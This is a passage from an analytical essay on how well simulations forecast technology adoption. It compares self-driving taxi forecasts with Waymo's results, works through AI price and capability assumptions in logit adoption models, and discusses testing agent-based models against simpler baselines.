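| Empty miles for every 100 with a passenger | 8 | 92 |

The number of trips per car was a good prediction, given that no such fleet existed at the time. The comparison is only approximate, because the California figures combine several cities, the fleet size is an estimate, and one ride can carry several people whose trips the simulation would count separately.

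The forecast of empty driving was too low by a factor of more than ten. Between July and September, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have had more cars than it needed in a slow summer, been preparing new areas, and positioned its cars less efficiently while freeway access was returning. But these temporary causes can't explain most of the gap, since about 41% of miles were already empty in the previous quarter.

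Part of the error probably comes from a simplification in the model. Every simulated trip started and ended at one of 734 points, the centres of the planning zones, so a car that dropped someone off was often already standing where the next passenger would appear. On an example day that Fagnant and Kockelman describe, one car made 31 trips and was already at the pickup point for 26 of them. Real passengers wait at thousands of addresses. The simulated cars also never drove to a depot for charging or cleaning.

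Fagnant and colleagues compared the 8% of miles driven empty in their simulation with the 51.5% driven empty by New York's yellow taxis, as a sign of how much self-driving fleets could improve on taxis. Waymo's share of empty miles is much closer to that of the yellow taxis than to that of the simulation.

The simulations were better at forecasting the direction of change. Fagnant and Kockelman found that empty driving shrinks as a fleet attracts more riders, because the next passenger is usually closer. In California, the share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured, then fell to 52% in the summer.

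The empty miles also undermine the $1-a-mile fare. In Fagnant and Kockelman's accounts, the average trip brings in $5.64 and costs about $5.00, of which $3.00 is for running the car and $2.00 for buying it. With California's share of empty miles, the car would drive almost 11 miles per trip instead of 6. If both costs rise in proportion, the trip costs about $9.00 and the operator loses more than $3.00 on it. To break even, the operator would have to charge about $1.60 a mile. That excludes the cost of the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck, which happened about four times per 100 rides in California.

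### Testing the response to the fare

Austin now has the service that Liu and colleagues simulated, but on a far smaller scale. Even at their highest fare, the simulation produced about 810,000 taxi trips a day in the region, which would require around 40,000 cars. Waymo has just over 300 cars there. If each carries as many rides as its cars in California, they make about 7,000 trips a day, less than 1% of the simulated taxi trips.

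A fleet of 300 cars could not carry 9% of Austin's trips even if everyone wanted to ride, and it covers only about 150 of the region's 5,300 square miles. The low share reflects how few cars there are and does not show that the model overestimated demand. A logit rule that offers the taxi to everyone cannot represent that shortage.

A fair test would include only trips that a Waymo car could have served, and compare Waymo's actual share of them with the share the model predicts for the same fare and wait. Ride counts alone aren't enough for this test because they don't show what passengers paid, how long they waited or how many gave up.

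The fares would also have to be in comparable dollars. For California's average ride of 4.25 miles, the four fares in the simulation range from $3.13 to $6.31, including the flat fee. Adding 40% as a rough allowance for inflation since 2015 raises them to about $4.40 to $8.80 today. With the same adjustment, the ride would cost about $6.00 at Fagnant and Kockelman's $1 a mile.

If such a ride actually costs $15, the fare is $3.53 a mile, or about $2.50 in 2015 dollars. The highest simulated fare was $1.49 a mile, including the flat fee, so the simulation would not directly predict today's demand. The result that half of all trips would switch at 50 cents a mile could still be true, but testing it would require someone to offer that fare.

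If fares rise at busy times, the average price on an app is not enough to compare self-driving taxis with human-driven ones, because it leaves out passengers who found the fare too high and didn't ride. The best evidence would come from an operator that charged similar passengers different fares at random and offered them all the same wait.

### The date came from outside the model

None of these simulations predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. Fagnant and colleagues quoted Google's plan to introduce one by 2017 and several carmakers' plans to sell cars with automated driving by 2020. Liu and colleagues used the planning agency's forecast of trips in 2020 because it was available, and added self-driving taxis, which did not yet exist in Austin.

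Bansal and Kockelman's simulation of car ownership was wrong mainly because it assumed that self-driving cars would go on sale too early. Households could buy a fully self-driving car from the simulation's first year if they were willing to pay enough. The simulation forecast that between 5% and 19% of private vehicles would be fully self-driving by 2025. The actual share was practically zero, because no carmaker was selling such a car to the public.

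All the scenarios therefore missed, including the most cautious one. The error is weak evidence about whether the survey measured willingness to pay correctly, since a household can't buy a product that isn't on sale, but it could still greatly change the forecast for 2045. If sales began in 2030 at the price and willingness to pay that the simulation assumed for 2015, its results after 15 years would apply to 2045, and the range would be 10% to 34% instead of 25% to 87%. If the technology became much cheaper before it went on sale, the share would be higher.

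Expert forecasts varied too widely to supply a reliable date. Bansal and Kockelman's review cites one consultancy that expected self-driving cars to make up about 10% of new sales by 2035 and another that expected 75%. One enthusiast predicted that self-driving cars would make 90% of all American trips by 2030.

### What scenarios excuse

The modellers could reply that they never promised these outcomes. Simoni and colleagues say they built two scenarios because the technology's cost, abilities and adoption were uncertain. In one, 90% of the people with access to a car have a self-driving car instead of an ordinary one. In the other, taxis are plentiful and cost half as much, and access to an ordinary private car falls from 90% of people to 60%. Much of the adoption in both scenarios is assumed, which is reasonable for a study of how road charges would work if self-driving cars became common.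 Bansal and Kockelman also warn that attitudes may change as people see their neighbours' cars, and that a well-publicised disaster could delay adoption by years.

This is a good defence of the results on fares. Liu and colleagues forecast what would happen at 50 cents a mile, and that forecast isn't wrong just because the real fare was different. The defence is weaker for the dates, because scenarios cover uncertainty only in the inputs the modeller varies. Bansal and Kockelman varied the price, willingness to pay and some safety regulations, but made the car available from the start in all eight scenarios. Because the scenarios share the same wrong date, even a wide range of results can miss the outcome.

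Reporting only some of a simulation's scenarios can also mislead readers. Eno Center for Transportation's *Preparing Our Towns & Cities for a Fleet of Self-Driving Vehicles* states that research results "suggest that 70 to 87 percent" of American light-duty vehicles will be fully self-driving by 2045. Those figures match the two highest of the eight results in Bansal and Kockelman's simulation, but the range omits the other six, which fall between 25% and 60%.

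## Assuming future prices and capabilities of AI services

A model of AI adoption needs a price for AI in every future year, just as the simulations of self-driving taxis needed a fare. The modeller has to supply these prices from outside the model, along with assumptions about what AI will be able to do each year. Past prices are the natural starting point, but estimates of how fast they fall range from almost nothing to more than 90% a year.

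### How AI prices have moved

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this cost falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

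The rate at which prices fall varies with the task and over time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems but only 7- to 10-fold on games. For a given level of performance, the fall slows from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A modeller who applied the average of 13-fold a year for five years would ignore this slowdown and project a price about 370,000 times lower.

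List prices have fallen much less. AI companies charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. AI gets cheaper mainly because new models can do more for a similar price. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies.

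| Price | Period | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | Since 2023 | −92% (13-fold) | Roodman and Bye |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability and other features | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | −71% | Zhang and colleagues |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | Zhu |
| Average price paid per token | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | −17% | Zhang and colleagues |
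| List price per token of the same model | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | −7% | Zhu |
| Average list price of the models on sale | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | +7% | Zhu |

The right price assumption depends on which model the firm buys. A firm that keeps the same model pays about the same a year later. A firm satisfied with last year's performance could cut its costs by more than 90% by switching to the cheapest model that offers it. A firm that always buys the best model may save nothing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but that flagship prices show almost no trend.

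American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). A firm's total spending can rise even as the price per unit of performance falls, if the firm uses more AI or chooses better models.

Prices could also stop falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and a lasting shortage of chips or memory would push prices up. Two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after launching at low prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr adds that investors cover AI companies' losses, so this subsidy may explain part of the fall in prices.

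### What a 13-fold fall does to adoption

Suppose 20% of firms use AI at today's price, which counts as 1. The odds of adoption are the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't, or 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If attractiveness in a logit rule depends on the logarithm of the price, the odds at price p are

odds = 0.25 × p^(−β)

where β is the price sensitivity. At today's price the odds are 0.25 whatever the value of β, so every value matches today's adoption exactly. A 13-fold fall multiplies the odds by 13^β:

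β = 0.3: odds = 0.25 × 2.16 = 0.54, share = 0.54 / 1.54 = 35%

β = 1: odds = 0.25 × 13 = 3.25, share = 3.25 / 4.25 = 76%

Knowing β precisely would not settle the forecast. With the logarithm, a cut from $100 to $50 has the same effect as a cut from $2 to $1. If attractiveness depends on the price itself, each dollar counts the same, and the odds are

odds = 0.25 × exp[b × (1 − p)]

With β = 1 in the first formula and b = 1 in the second, a 1% price cut from today's level raises the odds by about 1% in both, so they have the same price sensitivity today as well as the same adoption. After the 13-fold fall, p is 1/13 and the second formula gives odds of 0.25 × exp(12/13) = 0.63, or a share of 0.63 / 1.63 = 39%.

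| Price | Logarithm, β = 0.3 | Logarithm, β = 1 | Price itself, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 20.5% | 21.7% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 33% | 29% |
| 1/13 | 35% | 76% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A trial with a 10% discount could help to estimate β but could not show which formula is right, because the last two columns differ by only 0.1 percentage points at that price. They differ by 4 points at half price and by 38 points after the 13-fold price fall.

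Neither formula is convincing at the extremes. The first implies that every firm would use AI if it were free, but many firms don't use the free chatbots that already exist. The second implies that 60% of firms wouldn't use AI even if it were free, however good it was.

A formula fitted to a narrow range of prices is unreliable for prices far outside that range. New York's planners tested peak tolls from $9 to $23, a range of less than threefold. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the price of AI falls by more than that in six months.

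### The fee and the other costs of using AI

Besides the service fee, a firm that adopts AI pays to connect it to its systems, train staff and check the results. If the fee is a fifth of the total cost and the other costs stay the same, a 13-fold fall in the fee reduces the total to 0.8 + 0.2 / 13 = 0.815 of its original level, a saving of only 18%. With β = 1 for the total cost, adoption rises from 20% to 23%, compared with 76% if the total cost fell 13-fold.

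The modeller also has to know whether β measures sensitivity to the fee or to the total cost. If a sensitivity of 1 came from observed changes in the fee alone, the sensitivity to the total cost must be 5, because the fee is only a fifth of the total. Adoption then rises to 41%, close to the 39% from the second formula. The second formula behaves much as if the fee were a small part of a larger cost, which is a reason to prefer it when other costs are large.

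Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a formula for the benefit of using AI on a single task. With the fee added, it is

net benefit = R × V − (1 − R) × F − T − S − fee

R is the probability that the AI does the task correctly, V is the value of a correct result, and F is the cost of a failure. T is the cost of the time spent on the task, including checking, and S is the cost of interruptions and of switching between programs. Suppose a correct result is worth $20, a failure costs $30, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time. If T is $5, S is $1 and the fee is 50 cents, the net benefit is $8.50. A 13-fold fall in the fee would add 46 cents to the net benefit, while raising the success rate to 95% would add $2.50.

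Even the fee for a completed task may fall more slowly than the price per token, because models that reason at length use more tokens. Zhu could not establish that the capability-adjusted fee per task had fallen at all. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate, since Zhu had token counts from only one date and for only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI lists as the cheapest at each level.

### How AI use responds to price

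Zhang and colleagues used weekly sales on OpenRouter to estimate a logit rule of the same form as the first formula. They found a price sensitivity of 0.69, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 1.07. In the worked example, a sensitivity of 0.69 would give 59% adoption after the 13-fold price fall, and the ends of the range would give 36% and 80%.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of price sensitivity, however, describes how developers choose between models, not whether a firm starts to use AI. It may also be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture. As they acknowledge, a seller facing so little price sensitivity could normally earn more by raising its price.

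*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares suppliers of the same open model, one that anyone may run, to avoid differences in quality. When one supplier's price was 10% lower, developers bought about 11% more tokens from it. Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper suppliers. Demand across the whole market should respond less, because much of the extra demand for one supplier comes from others. But these are day-to-day responses, and firms may take years to find new uses for cheaper AI.

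Many buyers don't choose the cheapest option. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, describes overall demand as not very sensitive to price. It also found some evidence that very cheap models lead people to use AI for many more tasks.

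Price also explains little of the growth in use. Weekly volume on OpenRouter rose almost 14,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026. The capability-adjusted price in Zhang and colleagues' study fell about 27-fold over that period, so use would have grown only about 27-fold if it had risen in proportion to the fall in price. Better models, new applications and customers moving to the platform probably account for much of the rest. A modeller who attributed all the growth to price would greatly overestimate β.

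### Barriers that a lower price leaves in place

*Drivers of AI Adoption and Investment Intentions* (Alvaro-Taus, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026) analysed an early 2025 survey of small and medium-sized Irish firms. Firms that did not understand the benefits of AI were less likely to use it or plan to invest in it. Security concerns and poor access to finance also reduced investment plans.

Firms that named costs or staff skills as a barrier were more likely to plan an investment, probably because firms discover these problems once they seriously consider AI. A modeller who lowered the probability of adoption for every firm that complained about costs would get the relationship backwards.

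Some professionals may also be slow to hand over work that AI can do. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 shared instruction files for AI agents with descriptions of tasks in 748 occupations. In occupations that require at least a master's degree, the files matched the tasks less closely where pay was higher, and AI's technical capability could not explain this. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals can decide how quickly to automate it. The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, so they may not include agents that other professionals use privately.

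Barriers of this kind cap adoption. Suppose 40% of firms would not use AI at any price. The 20% that use it today are then a third of the firms that might, which gives odds of 0.5. With β = 1, the 13-fold fall raises those odds to 6.5, so 87% of the willing firms adopt. This is 52% of all firms, compared with 76% without the cap.

### Why capability is harder to assume than price

A modeller can write a future price as a single number, but a change in capability changes the product itself, so surveys of what firms would pay soon go out of date. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it has fallen to about 4% of its initial level. Developers typically withdraw a model after 16 months.

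How quickly preferences go out of date depends on the task. In programming, a leading model loses half its share of use in nine weeks. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. A survey about translation may therefore stay useful longer than one about programming.

Zhang and colleagues also found that capability matters more than price within the range of models on sale. Raising a model's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share, relative to the options outside their main sample, by about 15. With their estimate of β, cutting its price 13-fold multiplies that relative share by only about six.

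Future capability is also hard to extrapolate. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the leading models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A modeller who had not foreseen reasoning models would have expected less than half of this progress.

Even a correct forecast of benchmark scores would not show how useful AI will be to a firm. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Improving reliability may also have a sudden effect. In the single-task example, raising reliability from 90% to 95% adds $2.50, but if the AI became reliable enough for the firm to stop checking its work, the firm would also save most of the $5 it spends on staff time.

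The capability scale itself can be a problem. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But two of the three methods then gave a much slower fall in price, because the distances between the models had changed. An adoption rule that adds attractiveness for each point of capability needs those distances to be reliable as well as the ranking.

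A modeller can also easily count the same progress twice. Epoch AI's 13-fold fall is in the price of a fixed level of performance. If a modeller cuts the price 13-fold and also makes the product much better, the simulated firms get this year's performance at a price that applies only to last year's. The modeller can avoid this by either keeping performance fixed and using Epoch AI's price, or letting performance improve and using the price of the better model.

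### Varying several inputs together

A sensitivity analysis that changes only one input at a time can miss most of the uncertainty in a forecast. The next table shows the worked example with the three capability-adjusted falls in price, two price sensitivities and both formulas.

| Fall in price | Logarithm, β = 0.3 | Logarithm, β = 1 | Price itself, b = 0.3 | Price itself, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
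| 40% | 23% | 29% | 22% | 27% |
| 71% | 27% | 46% | 24% | 34% |
| 92% (13-fold) | 35% | 76% | 25% | 39% |

The lowest result is 22%. Assuming a 13-fold fall in price adds three percentage points, setting the price sensitivity to 1 adds five, and changing the formula adds one, if each change is made alone. Making all three together adds 54 points, rather than the nine that their separate effects sum to. A large fall in price matters much more if firms are sensitive to price and the effect of each further cut doesn't shrink.

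A full table becomes impractical with more inputs. Ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and an agent-based model needs several runs of each. Modellers can instead draw perhaps a thousand combinations at random and check which input values go with high or low adoption.

The inputs should also be consistent with each other. A chip shortage would probably keep prices high and delay better models, so a scenario that combines a severe shortage with rapid progress needs an explanation. Scenarios are useful for such linked assumptions, as long as at least one also varies the date when a new capability arrives. The forecasts of self-driving cars were wrong partly because none of their scenarios varied that date.

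Zhu's price study is a good example of how to report price estimates. Zhu decided in advance which estimate would be the main one, and it shows a fall of 40% a year. The study also reports the estimates from all six combinations of three statistical methods and two sets of benchmarks. These show falls of 29% to 59% a year, though two of the six are also consistent with no change in price.

An adoption forecast could do the same by naming its main scenario in advance and publishing the other results beside it. It should state whether the price is the fee or the total cost, what level of performance that price buys, and the range of prices at which anyone has observed firms' behaviour. The range from 22% to 76% is not a 90% interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the rows and columns. But if the price falls by 60%, a reader can look between the first two rows to see what the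 model would have predicted.

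## Testing on withheld data and against simpler models

Since a well-calibrated model can still forecast badly, a stricter test is to freeze the model at a chosen date, predict what happened afterwards, and compare its errors with those of much simpler methods. The modeller has to withhold the later data from every step before the forecast, including the choice between versions of the model.

Simulations need to be compared with simple methods because some outcomes are easy to predict. A forecast that is off by one percentage point is good if adoption rose by ten points, but poor if it rose by half a point.

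### Simple rivals for a forecast of AI adoption

In the Census Bureau's survey, for example, the share of American firms using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 19.8% in mid-April 2026. A forecaster could have used only the data through April to predict the figure for early October, then compared the prediction with the actual figure of 24.6%. The question's wording stayed the same throughout.

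| Rival | Assumption | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Adoption stays where it was in April | 19.8% | −4.8 |
| Straight line | Adoption keeps rising by 0.5 points a month | 22.6% | −2.0 |
| Logistic curve | The odds of adoption keep rising by 3.4% a month, with a ceiling of 100% | 22.9% | −1.7 |
| Bass model | p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 a year, with a ceiling of 100% | 24.0% | −0.6 |

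The first three forecasts use only the survey's own record, and an agent-based model would have had to miss by less than 1.7 points to beat all three. The Bass model came closest, but by luck. Its values for p and q are the illustrative ones from earlier, which nobody fitted to these data. Starting from November, the same equation would have predicted 20.9% for April, 1.1 points too high. Growth then happened to speed up. A wrong model can do well on a single test in this way, so a modeller needs to test against several cut-off dates and several series.

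The Bass model would have been difficult to fit properly with five months of data. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) cites an argument that the model needs a lot of data from around the time adoption accelerates, by which time a forecast is less valuable.

The withheld data should also come after the data used for fitting. Machine learning researchers often use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hide a random part of the data and predict it from the rest. This test is too easy for an adoption curve. If the modeller hides March but keeps February and April, the model only has to interpolate between them.

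### Measuring the error

For forecasts that give a single number, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss. The root mean squared error gives more weight to large misses:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

where e₁ is the first error and n is the number of forecasts. If four forecasts each miss by 2 points, both measures equal 2. If three miss by 1 point and one misses by 5, the mean absolute error is still 2, but the RMSE is 2.6. A modeller should choose the RMSE if one large error would do more harm than several small ones.

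Either measure can express how much a model improves on a rival:

improvement = 1 − (model's error / rival's error)

A model that misses by 1.5 points where a straight line misses by 2 is 25% better.

Ranges need a different measure. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times out of ten, but a forecaster could easily achieve that with ranges too wide to be useful. The interval score takes both width and misses into account. For a 90% range it is

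score = width + 20 × distance from the range to the outcome

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model forecasts 24% to 30% and another forecasts 26% to 28%. If the outcome is 27%, they score 6 and 2, so the narrower range wins. If the outcome is 29%, the first still scores 6, but the second scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. With a factor of 20, forecasters get the best average score by giving the range they really believe has a 5% chance of being too high and a 5% chance of being too low.

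### How many adoption models have passed such a test

Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed 43 papers that used real data to build agent-based models of how innovations spread, from farming methods to phone apps. They found that few tested their models on independent data, and even fewer on later data. Several studies of farmers in Chile, Uganda and Thailand, for example, calibrated and validated their models on the same data.

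The review names four papers that split their data by date. One modelled water-saving technology in Valladolid, Spain, calibrating on the first quarter of 2006 and testing on the next two quarters. Another modelled purchases in a free app with paid extras, calibrating on 60 days of data and testing on the next 30. Both test periods were so short that a no-change forecast might also have done well. The other two papers were about rooftop solar panels, and Zhang and Vorobeychik helped write one of them, so they are not neutral judges of its method. The review is ten years old, and later modellers may have tested more.

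### Rooftop solar in San Diego

Solar panels are a good test case because public records show when and where households installed them. *Design of Social and Economic Incentives and Information Campaigns* (Vorobeychik, 2013) lists the data that the San Diego project planned to use: property records, the census, surveys, electricity use and prices, and records from California's solar subsidy programme. The project also planned to count neighbours with panels on the same block, in the same ZIP code and in adjacent ones.

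In *Data-driven agent-based modeling, with application to rooftop solar adoption*, Lakkaraju, Zhang and colleagues (2016) estimated an adoption rule from individual households' decisions before they ran the simulation, instead of adjusting the rule until the simulated total matched the observed one. The rule gives each household without panels a probability of buying them, and the researchers looked for the weights that made the recorded decisions most probable. They then applied it to every simulated household. When one household buys panels, its neighbours' probabilities change.

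The researchers split the data by date. They used only the earlier part to estimate the rule and cross-validate it, then compared the simulation with adoption in the later part, both in total and for individual households. For the individual decisions they used a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability the model gave to what happened by the probability a simpler baseline gave it. If a household bought panels, and the model had given that a probability of 4% and the baseline 2%, the ratio doubles. If the household did not buy, the ratio falls by about 2%, because the model gave that outcome 96% and the baseline 98%. Multiplying over all households shows which of the two predicted better overall.

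Lakkaraju and colleagues built a second agent-based model, based on one that Palmer, Sorda and Madlener had developed for Italy, and calibrated it to total adoption in San Diego over the same period. The model with the estimated household rule predicted the later data better. Zhang and Vorobeychik conclude that calibrating to totals tends to cause overfitting, where the model matches accidents in the data that won't recur. This is plausible, because household records contain far more information than totals.

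The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers built their own version of the losing model, and the original was designed for another country. Beating another agent-based model is also a weaker test than beating the best simple forecast of the total. For a planner who needs only the total, a comparison with a straight line or a Bass model would be more important.

*Determinants of spatio-temporal patterns of energy technology adoption* (Robinson and Rai, 2015) suggests when the extra detail is worthwhile. It compares four versions of a model of household solar adoption in Austin from 2004 to 2013. A version based only on households' finances predicted total adoption well, but the model needed attitudes and social ties to predict where the adopters lived and who they were. Similarly, a forecast of AI use among all American firms may not need a network of firms that imitate each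 other, even if a forecast for each sector does.

### The Austrian economy

The most detailed comparisons with simpler models come from economics. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated Austria with one agent for each of its roughly 8.9 million people, along with its firms, government bodies and a bank. The firms belong to 62 industries that buy from one another. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) calls this model the most influential of its kind so far.

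The researchers started the model from 39 different quarters between early 2010 and the autumn of 2019. Each time, they calibrated it to that quarter, ran it 500 times for up to three years and averaged the results. They compared it with four rivals. The simplest, known as AR(1), predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth alone:

growth next quarter = a + b × growth this quarter

A VAR(1) does the same for several series at once, so exports, for example, can help predict GDP. A VECM also includes long-run relationships between the series. The fourth comparison model was a DSGE model, the type that central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan ahead according to economic theory.

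The table shows the RMSE of each model's GDP forecasts, as an approximate percentage of GDP. Poledna and colleagues report most of these results as improvements over a rival model, so the errors in those cases are calculated from the improvements.

| Model | After one quarter | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR(1) | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
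| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

After three years, the agent-based model's error was 49% smaller than the VAR(1)'s but 3% larger than the AR(1)'s. The VAR(1) is a weak benchmark because it estimates many relationships from a short record. The VECM had the smallest error in all three columns.

None of the differences between the agent-based model's GDP forecasts and those of the AR(1) or VAR(1) is statistically significant, not even the 49% difference. The forecasts from the 39 starting points cover heavily overlapping periods, and the whole test period contains only about three separate three-year spans. People forecasting the spread of AI will have the same problem, because three-year forecasts made a month apart cover mostly the same period.

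The close match with the AR(1) is not very surprising, because the simulated firms and households also use AR(1) equations to predict growth and inflation. This is a sensible way to model expectations, but it means that the detail about people and industries added little accuracy to the GDP forecast.

Better inputs helped much more. When Poledna and colleagues gave the agent-based model the actual values of exports, imports and government spending, its error after three years fell from about 3.0% to 1.3%. The AR(1) with the same inputs had an error of 1.4%. These were conditional forecasts that used inputs nobody would have known in advance.

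The test also used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time. Austria publishes its tables of trade between industries only after four or five years. Using this later data probably favours the agent-based model over the statistical models, which don't use those tables.

### Other countries and smaller models

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* extended the comparison to 38 countries, with forecasts starting in 20 quarters from 2013 to 2017. The Austrian model's GDP error was 3% to 12% larger than that of the AR(1), depending on how far ahead it forecast. Its error was 12% to 22% larger for household consumption but about 30% smaller for investment.

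The researchers then built their own model, which added a housing market and more realistic households, and calibrated seven parameters on data up to early 2013. Its GDP error was 38% to 63% smaller than that of the AR(1). This is the best result for an agent-based model in any of these comparisons, and it suggests that calibration can greatly improve forecasts.

The calibration gave three of the behavioural rules no weight in any of the 38 countries, including the rule that lets each firm form its own growth forecast, so the forecasts improved partly because these rules were left out. The researchers also chose the seven parameters because these seemed to improve forecasts the most. If they judged this on the test period, some of the improvement comes from hindsight.

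Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, took the opposite approach, using about 2,000 agents and a single table of trade between industries. For Austria, the mean absolute error of the growth forecasts was 1.22 percentage points over nine years. Jaraiz emphasises the error of 0.42 points in the five years without a crisis, which is close to that of the best Austrian forecasting institute. The forecasts for the other four years must then have been off by about 2.2 points on average, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a crisis is coming. The model also overestimated German growth by 3.7 points on average and French growth by 2.8.

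Agent-based models may be most useful for forecasting crises. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that the usual way of solving DSGE models suppresses the feedback through which crises develop, and that agent-based models preserve it. If so, average accuracy over mostly calm years would hide the advantage. A modeller who expects a sudden wave of AI adoption could make the same argument, but would have to specify the conditions for the wave beforehand. Otherwise, the modeller could count any wave as a success and explain away its absence.

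### When identical starts end differently

Even a perfect model can't predict an outcome that depends on chance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) demonstrated this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. All participants saw the names of the songs and bands, and some also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

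The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds". Each world began with no downloads, and participants saw only the download counts from their own world. Although the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, different songs became popular in each. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The differences between worlds were larger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable.

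Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Managers may copy each other less than these listeners did, because choosing a free song is much easier than buying software for a firm, and a firm can try a product before it commits.

Copying among customers can limit how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose two AI vendors start with one customer each, and every new customer chooses a vendor with a probability equal to its current market share. In the long run, the first vendor is equally likely to end up with any share between 0% and 100%. Even a forecaster who knows this rule exactly can do no better than predict 50%, which will miss by 25 percentage points on average. More computing power or a better survey would not reduce this error.

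The outcome becomes more predictable as customers accumulate. If the first vendor has 70 of the first 100 customers, there is a 90% chance that its final share will be between about 62% and 77%. The total number of customers is certain from the start, because every new customer buys from someone. Total adoption of AI may likewise be easier to forecast than the winning vendor, unless firms also copy each other's decisions about whether to adopt.

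Chance also makes models hard to test, because the real economy runs only once. If a model gives a vendor a 30% chance of winning and the vendor wins, the model may still have been right. A test needs outcomes from many countries or sectors, to check whether events the model gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

### Uses other than forecasting

Many modellers would reply that their models were never meant to forecast. In *Why Model?* (2008), the modeller Joshua Epstein lists 16 reasons to build a model other than prediction, such as explaining a phenomenon, guiding data collection and revealing uncertainties. He gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when and where the next one will happen.

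This is a fair defence of a model that explains something, but explanations also need evidence. *Agent-based modeling and simulation for economic markets* (Jamali and Lazarova-Molnar, 2026) describes one approach, testing whether a proposed mechanism reproduces several observed patterns at once. For example, a study of birds that eat pests on coffee farms used nine patterns from field observations to compare theories of how the birds look for food. Falling prices can produce an S-shaped curve too, so a model of imitation would be more convincing if it also reproduced which firms adopted first and how adoption clustered among competitors, and if a model without imitation did not.

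Comparing policies involves prediction. A modeller who says a subsidy would raise adoption more than a training programme is predicting how adoption would differ under the two policies. Zhang and Vorobeychik therefore consider predictive accuracy essential for models that guide policy.

When modellers compare two runs, errors cancel out only partly, even though both runs share the same faults. Suppose a subsidy raises the odds of adoption by half. It adds 2.3 percentage points if 5% of firms would otherwise adopt, but 10 points if 50% would. A model that starts from the wrong level of adoption therefore gets the size of the effect wrong, although it may still rank two subsidies correctly.

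Passing a test on later data does not show that a model can forecast the effects of a very different policy. The 2015 conference version of the San Diego study found that giving free solar panels to low-income households would increase adoption much more than subsidies like California's. The model had successfully forecast the adoption trend, but under the existing type of subsidy. Most of the households had faced prices far above zero, so the finding depends on the form of the adoption rule as well as on the data.

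Two models of New York gave very different forecasts for the same policy. *A validated multi-agent simulation test bed to evaluate congestion pricing policies* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) simulated more than 8 million residents. Its model came within 8% of passenger counts at transit stations, but the median difference on selected roads was 29%. It forecast 127,000 fewer car trips under an earlier proposal to charge drivers, while a report based on a spreadsheet model forecast 59,000 fewer. Comparing the simulation with current traffic could not establish which forecast was right.

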